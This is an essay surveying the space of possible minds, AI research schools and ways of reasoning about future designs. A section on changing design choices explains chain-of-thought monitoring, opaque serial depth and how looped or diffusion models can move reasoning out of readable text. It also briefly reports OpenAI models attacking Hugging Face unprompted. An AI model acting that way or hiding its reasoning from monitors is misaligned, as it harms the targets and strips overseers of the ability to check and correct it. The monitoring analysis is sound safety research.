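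A good test of the gap is an AI agent of 2026, such as one of the coding agents that Ye and colleagues asked to implement whole repositories and prove them correct. Its computational complexity is clearly high, but its level of interaction depends on whether people run it alone or in a team with other agents.

The agent's agency depends on what we count as the system. Suppose the agent has a fixed budget that would last 10 hours if it worked carefully but only 2 hours if it kept rereading the same files. If the system is this one run of the agent, its choices determine how long it lasts, and the calculation is the same as for the robot with no technician. If the system is the underlying model, its agency over those 10 hours is close to zero, because the stored weights survive whatever the agent does. Over several years the model's agency could be different, because developers may withdraw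 a model that behaves badly.

The informal argument for low agency is stronger than the formula. Developers can restart a failed run from a saved copy. Shanahan notes that a pause of any length between two tokens doesn't change what a language model goes on to write, while a mouse running from a cat can't pause its brain. If agency means self-maintenance, the gap therefore still seems to exist in 2026. Rosenbloom calls any system with a mind and goals an agent. On a scale of how well systems pursue goals, a coding agent would rank far above most animals on its own kind of task.

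This also suggests that the gap would be easy to close. A company could delete its backups and make an AI's electricity supply depend on the money it earns. That would raise the AI's agency without changing its program. Companies have obvious reasons not to do this, so the gap partly reflects what people want from machines and not only what they can build.

### Dimensions that are easier to measure

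Michael Levin, a biologist and one of Solé's co-authors, had earlier proposed a dimension with units, the "cognitive light cone", which measures how far away in space and time the largest goals a system can pursue lie. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after their death. A goal 100 years away is about 900,000 times as distant in time as one an hour away. A system's goals are hard to identify, however. A language model can write a plan for the next century without pursuing any goal that distant, so researchers would have to examine what it works towards as well as what it writes.

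Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2025 comparing minds by the pressures that shaped them. Evolution selected animals for survival in a dangerous physical and social world. Developers train language models to imitate human text, then to solve set problems and please users. This dimension has categories instead of a scale, but people usually know which category a system belongs to. It may also explain the agency gap, because nothing in a language model's training resembles the millions of years in which animals that failed to protect themselves left no descendants.

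### What an empty region means

Solé and colleagues argue that the large empty regions in their charts are not accidental. They give three explanations: evolution happened not to reach them, physical constraints rule them out, or engineers' designs and methods have not yet reached them. The other charts add two more explanations.

| Why a region may be empty | Example | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
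| The definitions exclude it | Rosenbloom's socialised agent, if it had no awareness | Only different definitions |
| People can't apply the concept | Shanahan's conscious but inscrutable being | Finding a way to interact with such a being |
| Physics prevents it | Block's table of every conversation | Nothing |
| Evolution never went there | Logic circuits made from engineered cells | Engineering |
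| Nobody has built it yet | Before language models, a machine that could converse on any subject | New techniques |

Definitions alone can rule out a large part of a chart of possible minds. If each of Rosenbloom's ten full-spectrum abilities were simply present or absent, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But he describes a socialised agent as an aware, situated agent in a social environment, which rules out the 384 combinations in which an agent is socialised but lacks awareness or isn't situated. No experiment could find such an agent, and we learn nothing about nature or engineering from its absence.

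Shanahan calls the empty region of his chart the "void of inscrutability". It would hold any being that is highly conscious but not at all like a human. He imagines an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a whole human society's, but which we find completely incomprehensible and cannot share a world with. Shanahan thinks it is a mistake to say that this entity might be conscious in some way we could never detect, because words like "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe together. If the entity belongs on the chart at all, he puts it next to the brick, although a third axis for complexity would place the two far apart.

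Whether this is right depends on whether there can be facts about consciousness that no human could discover. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that there can be, using the experience of bats as his example. If Nagel is right, the void might be full of minds that we can't recognise. Shanahan's axes make the void likely to look empty in any case, because people developed the vocabulary of consciousness by talking about each other, and it applies best to things that resemble them.

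The three explanations from Solé and colleagues lead to different predictions. A region that physics rules out will stay empty however hard engineers try, whereas one that evolution merely missed may fill quickly. For most of the history of computing, no system in their third space combined high cognitive complexity with rich conversation, but large language models then filled that region. In 2010, nobody could have told from the chart whether the region was impossible to fill or just difficult.

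We should also expect some regions to be empty by chance. Suppose we divide a three-dimensional chart into eight regions by cutting each dimension in half. If we place 30 systems at random, the chance that a particular region stays empty is (7/8)³⁰, or about 2%, and the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 14%. An empty region would then be fairly good evidence that something keeps systems out. But real systems are not independent, because animals inherit their designs from common ancestors and engineers copy each other. If the 30 systems belonged to only five families, and each family occupied a single region, at least three of the eight regions would have to be empty. Shared origins weaken the evidence that a given number of cases provides, as they do with the failures of separately written programs.

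A better way to interpret an empty region is to test designs that would fall inside it. Prinz and colleagues tested many lobster circuits with a strong connection from the second neuron to the third. Almost none of the successful circuits had one, which shows that such circuits rarely work. They could do this because every point in their space corresponded to a circuit that a computer could run. Solé and colleagues similarly recommend experiments on unfamiliar materials. They think hybrids of living and artificial parts offer the best chance of reaching unoccupied regions, though they warn that engineered parts can disrupt living cells in unexpected ways.

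## Research schools as known points in the space

Most engineers belong to a research school, a community of AI researchers who share methods and a view of what an intelligent system is. They build variations on what their school already knows how to build, so the schools show which parts of the design space people have explored and how well the systems there have worked.

### A survey of techniques and kinds of system

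Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020), in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, separate two things that researchers often mix up under the word "paradigm". A technique is a method for building systems, such as neural networks. A kind of system, which they call an "artefact", is a conception of what the finished system does, such as holding a conversation. A kind of system is in effect a very loose specification, and a technique is a family of implementations. The combination of the two can matter for safety. For example, people find it hard to see why a deep neural network classifies something as it does, but they can read the conditions in a simple decision tree.

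The 14 techniques are general machine learning, declarative machine learning (which learns readable rules), parametric machine learning (such as support vector machines), neural networks, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, evolutionary methods, knowledge representation and reasoning, planning, heuristic search, information retrieval, natural language processing, multi-agent systems and cognitive approaches. A panel of researchers agreed on ten kinds of system after several rounds of proposals:

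| Kind of system | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Perceives its surroundings and acts | Robotic cleaner |
| Estimator | Turns an input into an estimate | Medical diagnostic model |
| Provider | Answers requests in a set format | Translation service |
| Dialoguer | Holds a conversation | Virtual tutor |
| Creator | Makes new things from patterns or examples | Generator of faces |
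| Extractor | Searches a store of knowledge | Expert system |
| Organism | Lives off its environment and reproduces | Computer worm |
| Optimiser | Finds the best combination under constraints | Train scheduler |
| Swarm | Coordinates independent units | Group of drones |
| Extender | Adds to the abilities of a person or another system | Memory aid for people with dementia |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues searched AI Topics, an archive run by the AI researchers' association AAAI, for words linked to each category to see which categories had dominated. The archive held about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017. About 11,000 were research papers, and most of the rest were media articles. In the research papers, knowledge representation and reasoning made up almost half of the mentions of techniques in the 1980s. Multi-agent systems peaked around 2000, and general machine learning became more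 important from 2005.

They then repeated the count on the roughly 1,500 research papers that mentioned a safety issue. The same techniques and kinds of system became prominent in these papers, but later than in the first count.

| | Prominent in AI research | Prominent in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s |
| Extractors | Late 1980s | Early 1990s |
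| Planning | Late 1990s | A few years later |
| Agents | Late 1990s | Early 2000s |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimate that safety research lags about five years behind a newly popular approach to AI. They say engineers more often consider safety from the start. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, describes safety work on aircraft, medicines and the internet as a reaction to new technology too, so AI may not be unusual.

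The estimate is rough because it rests on four peaks in smoothed curves, and 1,500 papers over 48 years is an average of only 31 a year. A paper that contains the word "agent" doesn't necessarily describe building one. The archive may also lack papers from relevant conferences, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest as one reason they found almost nothing that linked reinforcement learning to safe exploration. They listed 22 safety issues, which with 14 techniques and 10 kinds of system make 3,080 combinations, or about two for every safety paper. Most of the papers concerned a few popular combinations.

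The data also end in 2017, the year Google's researchers introduced the transformer. A 2026 coding assistant would fall under at least three of the techniques (neural networks, reinforcement learning and natural language processing) and could count as a dialoguer, an agent, a creator or an extender.

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Research spread more evenly across the topics until about 2012 and then became more concentrated, probably because of deep learning. According to *Brainrot* (2026), papers on generative AI rose from about 15% of those at leading conferences in 2022 to about half in 2025, while papers on safety rose from about 600 to more than 2,000. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety research more narrowly and found that its share of papers at ten conferences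 grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

None of these studies measured the delay again, and any new estimate would depend on the starting date. A five-year delay would end in 2022 if counted from the transformer's invention, or in late 2027 if counted from the release of ChatGPT. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, so either the earlier starting date is right or the delay has become shorter.

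Research can be concentrated in one school and still cover many topics. *Paper Espresso* (2026) measured the diversity of topics in recent AI papers by their entropy, which held steady at about 7.9 bits. About 240 (2^7.9) equally common topics would have the same entropy. Many of the topics in these papers can still concern the same kind of network.

### Nine schools compared

The 14 techniques divide AI too finely for some purposes and too coarsely for others, since "neural networks" covers most current AI. The table uses nine schools instead.

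| School | What it takes intelligence to be | Where its knowledge is | What people design and what the system learns | How it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | Drawing correct conclusions from explicit statements | Facts and rules that people can read | People write nearly everything | Searches for a proof or plan and follows it |
| Probabilistic modelling | Updating beliefs correctly on evidence | A graph of variables with probabilities | People usually draw the graph, and data set the probabilities | Takes the action with the best expected result |
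| Evolutionary methods | Whatever does well under selection | A population of candidate designs | People choose the score and the possible changes, and selection finds the design | As the winning design determines |
| Large transformers with reinforcement learning | Predicting text, then succeeding at tasks | Weights, and the text in front of the model | People choose the architecture, data and rewards, and training sets the weights | Writes tokens, some of which operate tools |
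| Other sequence models | Mostly the same as for transformers | Weights, and a compact memory or a draft | The same, with a different architecture or training task | Writes tokens in order or revises a whole draft |
| Learned world models | Predicting what one's actions will lead to | The weights of a learned simulator | People set the goals, and the system learns the simulator | Tries actions in the simulator first |
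| Hybrids | Recognising patterns and also reasoning exactly | Weights and explicit rules | People write the rules or the checker, and the network learns | The two parts divide the work |
| Cognitive architectures | A fixed set of abilities working together, as in people | Separate long-term and short-term memories | People design the memories and the control cycle, and the system learns facts and rules | Repeatedly proposes, selects and applies an action |
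| Brain-inspired designs | Doing what brains do | Connections between neuron-like units, or a probabilistic model | People copy principles from biology, and the system learns the details | Varies; in active inference, seeks expected observations and information |

As of December 2026, the strongest general systems are large transformers further trained with reinforcement learning, and no other school has produced general systems close to them. Symbolic, probabilistic and evolutionary methods remain the best tools for some narrower jobs, and hybrids have produced some of the strongest systems in mathematics. Purely non-transformer language models, learned world models, cognitive architectures and brain-inspired designs are mainly research programmes, and most of their results are at a much smaller scale.

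### Rules, probabilities and selection

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, shows what the symbolic school meant by knowledge. It held several hundred rules, such as one that inferred a bacterium's likely identity from its shape, its reaction to a stain and whether it grew without oxygen. In a 1979 test on ten cases, outside specialists approved 65% of its recommendations, compared with at most 62.5% for any of the Stanford doctors. Hospitals never adopted it. An expert had to state each rule and a programmer had to write it down, and the rules were useless outside their subject.

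*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) recounts that researchers discussed neural networks at the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, but that the symbolic school seemed to be ahead for the rest of the century. Its best-known success was Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997. Symbolic programs can still do things that no network can do alone. In 2016, one proved that however you divide the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, one group will contain three numbers with a² + b² = c². The number of ways to divide them has more than 2,300 digits, too many to check one by one, so the program used logic to rule out huge numbers of cases at once.

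The probabilistic school grew out of the uncertainty of most real evidence. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights and a sprinkler runs on 10%, independently, and that either one makes the grass wet. The grass is wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of mornings, so wet grass raises the probability that the sprinkler ran from 10% to 0.10/0.28 = 36%. If you then learn that it rained, the probability falls back to 10%, because the rain already explains the wet grass. A plain rule such as "if the grass is wet, suspect the sprinkler" can't adjust the probability in this way.

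Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, from the 1980s, made such calculations practical for many variables. A complete table for 30 yes-or-no variables needs about a billion probabilities. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, a network needs at most 240 (30 × 2³). In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues used a probabilistic model to recognise unfamiliar handwritten characters from a single example. Its error rate was 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. But Lake and colleagues had built in the knowledge that people write characters with strokes, and researchers have not found a similar starting point for every subject.

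Evolutionary methods need less understanding of the problem and more trials. For example, a design might have 100 on-off switches, half of them set correctly, and a score that counts the correct ones. Flipping a random switch and keeping the change only if the score rises takes about 450 tries on average to get them all right. If the score only showed whether the whole design was perfect, this method would be no better than guessing among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The school therefore depends on measuring partial success. It has produced good designs that engineers would not have drawn, such as a bent-wire antenna that NASA flew in 2006.

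The evolutionary school's best recent results use language models to suggest changes. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to rewrite programs, scored the results and kept the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) suggests that all three of these schools are fundamentally similar because they apply rules to search a space of hypotheses. Most of AI looks alike at that level of description. The schools differ in what they search through (proofs, explanations or whole designs) and in how they judge whether they are getting closer.

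### Large transformers

Predicting the next token teaches a transformer a great deal about the world, but it rewards the model for writing what people would probably write, even if that is wrong. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for succeeding at a task. The developer sets a problem with a checkable answer and the model makes several attempts. One popular method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so developers need problems that it solves only some of the time.

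*Paper Espresso* found that research on reinforcement learning has shifted from rewards based on people's preferences towards this method and other uses of checkable rewards. This kind of training can be done on a very large scale. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model to act as an agent in 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run programs and see the results.

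K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which Kimi (2026) describes as a record for a model that anyone can download. It uses 104 billion of them (3.7%) for any one token, because a small router network sends each token to only a few "expert" blocks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the earlier scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, a later version of K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The closed models include Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presents it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model, particularly at cybersecurity and long tasks.

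Transformers now handle more than text. A standard way to input a 224 × 224 pixel image is to cut it into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most models use a separate network to prepare the patches, but *Gemma 4 31B*, Google's description of its open Gemma models, says that the 12-billion-weight version instead passes image patches and sound through a simple layer into the same transformer that processes the text.

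The same approach now extends to robotics, which used to belong to other schools. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how the general-purpose Argon model taught a four-legged robot to open a pedal bin and throw away drink cans. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin, practised on it and then controlled the real robot. It also scored 87% on a spatial reasoning test, higher than any other leading model.

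### Other ways to model a sequence

Ordinary attention needs more memory as a text gets longer because the model keeps a record of every earlier token. In a typical design, each attention unit (called a head) stores two lists of 128 numbers per token. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead update a memory of fixed size as they process text. A related method called linear attention does the same. In K3's version of linear attention, each head's memory is a single table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary head stores that many numbers after 64 tokens and 15,625 times as many after a million tokens.

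K3's method stores values in a table of fixed size, so it has to lose some information. It stores each value under a key, which is a list of numbers, and corrects the table whenever a key returns the wrong value. Correcting one value can change another. Suppose a table has just two numbers, and the model stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), so the table is (5, 0). To look up a key, the model multiplies each number in the key by the matching number in the table and adds the results, so the key (0.6, 0.8) returns 3. If the right value for that key is 1, the error is −2, and the model adds −2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the table, which becomes (3.8, −1.6). The new key now returns 1, but the old key returns 3.8 instead of 5. Larger tables have room for more keys that don't interfere with each other, but the number is always limited.

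Moonshot uses both methods in Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* show full attention in about one layer in four and linear attention in the rest. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes the model as essentially a scaled-up version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear. Part of this school's approach is therefore already used in a leading model, but as a component rather than a replacement for the transformer.

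Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with noise and gradually clean it up. A diffusion model for text starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each pass. It can write 256 tokens in 32 passes of eight, while an ordinary model, which writes one token at a time, needs 256 passes. But it chooses the tokens in each pass separately, so they may not fit together. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers and the model fills in both words at once, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. In 2025 a team in China trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, and it performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size.

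Diffusion is a way of generating something and the transformer is an architecture, so one model can use both, as LLaDA does. *Paper Espresso* found that image diffusion models have also been moving from an older architecture, the U-Net, to transformers.

Recursive models repeatedly apply one small network to their own answer. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung trained one with just 7 million weights that solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding the rule behind coloured grids. Many large language models of the time did worse. But she had trained the model only on puzzles of that type, and it could do nothing else.

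### Learned simulators and hybrids

A transformer chatbot learns about the world as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers in the world-model school deliberately train a simulator and have the system plan with it. DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to predict how a game will respond to each action, then practises on sequences of play that it predicts. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

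Researchers in this school disagree about what the simulator should predict. Video models generate every pixel of the next frame. Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that most pixels, such as those showing how each leaf on a tree moves, are unpredictable and irrelevant, and that a model should predict an abstract representation instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), trained on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, predicts such a representation. It planned each movement of a robot arm in about 16 seconds, while a video-generating model took about four minutes. The arm's tasks were simple, such as picking up a cup and putting it down somewhere else.

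Rao's account of Argon suggests one way the schools may fit together. Argon can also steer a video world model, adjusting its actions to what the video shows. The transformer supplies the goals and judgement, while the world model supplies the predictions.

Hybrids combine neural networks with symbolic tools. DeepProbLog, which *AI Governance in Higher Education* gives as an example, connects a neural network to a program that reasons with probabilities. Suppose it has to add two handwritten digits. The network gives the first digit an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being a 5, and the second a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 2. The program applies the rules of addition and calculates that the total is 7 with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the example is labelled with a total of 7, training adjusts the network to make that answer more probable.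 The network can thus learn to read digits from labelled totals, without labels for the individual digits.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model suggested extra points and lines, and a symbolic program used them to search for a proof. The coding agents that wrote machine-checked proofs for whole repositories divide the work similarly.

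In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus argue that larger networks alone will not be enough, citing persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Scientific American reports that many researchers welcome hybrids of neural and symbolic methods as a way out of an unhealthy monopoly of neural networks. Whether events have supported this school depends on what counts as a hybrid. If a language model that runs code or calls a proof checker counts, most of the strongest agents of 2026 are hybrids. But if the symbolic part has to be built into the network's training, as in DeepProbLog, the school's results are still small. The broad definition fairly describes the whole system, but it gives little support to the criticism of scaling, because larger networks have also become much better at using these tools.

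### Designs modelled on people

Rosenbloom, who defined the three levels of intelligence described in the previous section, helped create Soar in the early 1980s with John Laird and Allen Newell. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed framework meant to support every task a mind can do. On each cycle it proposes possible actions, selects one and applies it. If it can't select one, it sets a goal of resolving the problem, then stores the solution as a new rule so that the same problem doesn't stop it again. In 1997 programs built on Soar flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise.

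Like other symbolic systems, the classic cognitive architectures needed people to write most of their knowledge. Language models have largely removed that burden, and in 2023 Theodore Sumers and colleagues pointed out that many agents built on them already resemble cognitive architectures, with separate memories and a repeated decision cycle. The classic architectures mostly influence how engineers arrange such agents, and they are still used as tools for psychology and specialised simulation.

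Brain-inspired research ranges from chips to theories of the whole mind. Intel's Hala Point, a machine completed in 2024, has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do, which can save a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference, a theory of perception and action. An active-inference agent has a probabilistic model of what it expects to observe, and it acts to bring those observations about and to learn more about the world. In 2025 the company Verses reported that AXIOM, a system based on these ideas, learned simple arcade games within 10,000 steps, fewer than comparable neural networks needed.

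*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) makes the strongest claim for copying the brain. Different areas of the cortex have visibly different structures, and Seol, an independent researcher, thinks it is a mistake to use one repeated transformer block for text, images and sound. K3's experts would not count as variety for Seol, because the experts in such a model have the same structure and differ only in their weights. Seol proposes a network of distinct modules, including one for vision, one for hearing and a transformer for memory.

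The best evidence for this is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design loosely based on the visual cortex, which learned from fewer pictures than later transformers needed. But the cortex is only one implementation of vision, and others may not need its structure. Seol also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a 1970s computer chip with about 3,510 transistors. They knew every connection, but the methods still did not reveal how the chip worked. Seol takes this as a warning to people who study networks, but it applies equally to anyone who hopes to derive a design from the structure of the brain. Models like Argon and Gemma handle text and images with the uniform design that Seol criticises.

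### Shared and rival specifications

Several schools of AI research have met the same specification in chess, which is to make legal moves and win. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by features that people had chosen. AlphaZero (2017) learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and examined only about 80,000 a second. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that played fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead. The specification allows many different moves in most positions, so the three programs would often choose differently, but a single tournament could rank them.

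Language models of different designs are even easier to compare. Ordinary transformers, Mamba and K3 all train to predict the next token, so a developer can give them the same text and see which predicts it best. LLaDA trains to fill in blanks instead, but both tasks teach a model which texts are probable, and the probability of a two-word text is the same whichever word you predict first.

Other disagreements are about what the system should do, which no tournament can settle. ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, is supposed to match human behaviour, including its flaws. With its standard settings, the time it takes to recall a fact it has used only once grows with the square root of the time since then, so recall takes ten times as long after 400 seconds as after 4. A language model that recalled the fact instantly would be a better assistant, but it would be a worse implementation of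 what ACT-R's designers want because it wouldn't reproduce the human delay.

Active inference and reinforcement learning can also differ on which action is right. In active inference, an agent's preferences are probabilities, and it scores an action by the logarithm of its preference for the expected observation, plus the information it expects to gain. Suppose an agent can eat a snack (preference 0.4) or open a drawer that holds either a red ball or a blue one, with equal chances (preference 0.3 for each colour). The snack scores ln 0.4 = −0.92, since the agent learns nothing from it. The drawer scores ln 0.3 + ln 2 = −1.20 + 0.69 = −0.51, where ln 2 is the information gained by seeing which colour the ball is, so the agent opens the drawer.

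An agent that treats the logarithms as rewards and maximises them, as AIXI would, eats the snack unless knowing the ball's colour will help it earn more reward later. A designer could make it choose as the active-inference agent does by adding a bonus for information to its rewards, but that would change the specification.

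## Reasoning from existing schools to designs not yet built

The nine schools cover only part of the design space. To reason about the rest, researchers combine existing parts, change one feature of a known design, extend a trend, or look for limits that apply to every design. They can also have a program generate new designs and test them.

### Combining known parts

The 14 techniques and ten kinds of system that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues listed make a grid of 140 pairs. A researcher can mark the pairs that people have built, pick an empty one, and ask what such a system would do and why no one has built it. Suppose the grid had no entry for planning and extenders. The researcher might propose a memory aid that works out each morning which reminders a person with dementia will need that day. The obstacle is that the aid would need to know a lot about the person's day. The 14 techniques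 also form 91 pairs, so a grid of systems that use two techniques at once would have 910 combinations.

In early 2025 a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, held discussions with AI researchers about what might follow today's large neural networks. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), the resulting report, proposes six directions. Each had to be possible but not necessarily likely, and had to come with a means of reaching its goal. One is quantum AI, and the table lists the other five.

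| Direction | What it might add | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic | More reliable reasoning that people can check | Networks spread knowledge over many weights, but symbolic programs need separate symbols |
| Neuromorphic (hardware that imitates neurons) | Small machines that use little power | Results vary between runs and between machines |
| Embodied | Common sense learned from touch, sight and movement | Skills learned in simulation may fail in the real world |
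| Multi-agent | Teams of specialists that check each other's work | Agents need common terms and ways to settle conflicts |
| Human-centred | Systems that understand the people they work with | Designers would have to build in social understanding from the start |

Jensen and colleagues contrasted several of these directions with language models, which they considered less effective at multi-step reasoning and brittle about the physical world. Since then, coding agents have implemented whole repositories and proved them correct, Argon has controlled a four-legged robot, and teams of language-model agents have become common. So the list was a good guide to the abilities people wanted next, but large transformers have supplied some of them without a new paradigm.

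A grid also can't include a technique that nobody has invented. One drawn in 2016 would have had a row for neural networks but nothing to suggest the transformer. And somebody still has to make the parts of a pair work together before it becomes a design, which is most of the problem in the neuro-symbolic case.

### Changing one design choice

Another method starts with a familiar system and a list of claims about it. For each claim, the researcher finds the feature it depends on, changes that feature, and asks whether the claim still has any support.

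Monitoring is a good example. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. A policy researcher quoted in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

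This kind of monitoring relies on a feature of ordinary transformers. While the model produces a token, information moves only upwards through the layers, and it can return to the lower layers only through a token the model has written. A long series of steps that each depend on the result of the last must therefore pass through the text.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measurement. It treats the network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, and counts the longest series of operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

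The smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies the ReLU (2 steps). The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the ReLU (4 steps). The output multiplies and adds (3 steps), so the total depth is 9. The calculated depth of the largest Gemma 3 model is at most 11,662.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

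depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here h is how many numbers represent each token within a layer, and n is the length of the text in tokens. For a model with 60 layers, h = 8,192 and n = 262,144, the bracket is 4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87, and the depth is 60 × 87 = 5,220. The table shows what happens when a designer changes one thing.

| Change | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,220 |
| Text twice as long | 5,280 |
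| Twice as many layers | 10,440 |
| All 60 layers run twice for each token | 10,440 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as hidden numbers instead of text | 5,220,000 |

Suppose a task needs 100,000 operations in sequence. The original model has to write at least 19 tokens along the way, while the model in the last row needn't write any. People can still read either model's answer and test whether it is right, but with the last model, there is no guarantee that long reasoning leaves a readable trace. That guarantee was already fairly weak, since 19 tokens could hardly explain 100,000 operations, although in practice models write far more than the minimum.

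This became a public argument in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a "looped" transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times. Kahn reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A former OpenAI safety researcher said that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

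*OpenAI Astra looped transformers* points out that reusing layers does not by itself remove the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would. The table supports this, since looping twice gives the same depth as doubling the layers. But a developer can add loops much more easily than layers, and many of the critics worried mainly about what other companies would do next. Redwood Research says Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Greater depth could be one reason, though the cause is unclear.

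A claim about one design sometimes still holds after a change that seems to rule it out. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that revises a block of text in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and hidden numbers from one round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque depth, the longest computation between readable steps, is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if nobody can read what passes between rounds. They then limited the hidden numbers to information about tokens that the model considered at least 3% likely. The model performed just as well on their benchmarks, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final word or one nearby. If the intermediate states count as readable, the opaque depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Monitors also did about equally well with the two models.

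With an ordinary language model, a reader can assume that earlier words influenced later ones and not the reverse. This assumption does not hold for DiffusionGemma, which can settle on a later word first and then revise an earlier one to fit.

The weakness of this method is that design choices interact. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on how DiffusionGemma converts its guesses into hidden numbers, and that heavy reinforcement learning might make those numbers unreadable. Redwood Research's measure leaves out such training so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains anything. The measure can therefore stay the same while the chain of thought becomes illegible. A flaw in the measure's definition can also inflate the depth, as Redwood Research says it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

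### Extending a trend

Forecasters more often pick a quantity that people have measured for years, fit a curve to it, and extend the curve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Three more years at that rate would make the quarterly additions about 16 times as large. Performance also follows trends, but those trends can change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the trend among pre-Astra reasoning models would have predicted.

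Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that today's way of building AI will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. The assumption is based partly on evidence that more computing power, more data and better algorithms are likely to keep producing gains. It is also practical, because nobody can plan to reduce risks without some idea of how developers will build the systems.

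A trend in scores can be used to predict roughly how capable the next systems will be, but it is little help in predicting what they will be like inside. Even a trend in a design feature can end with one company's decision. Redwood Research found that opaque depth has not risen much in open models in recent years. Extending that trend would predict little change next year, but a company that looped its model's layers twice would add as much depth as years of ordinary growth.

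The error in such forecasts depends on how much architecture matters. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Architecture* that it matters a good deal, though probably less than hardware. Developers repeatedly start over with new architectures, which they would be unlikely to do if the old ones were just as good. Better algorithms have improved performance about as much as better hardware has, and architecture is only one part of the algorithms. Suppose hardware and algorithms each make systems 16 times as effective over some period, for 256 times in total. If new architectures accounted for a factor of 4 in the algorithms' 16, developers who kept the old architecture would still have made their systems 64 times as effective.

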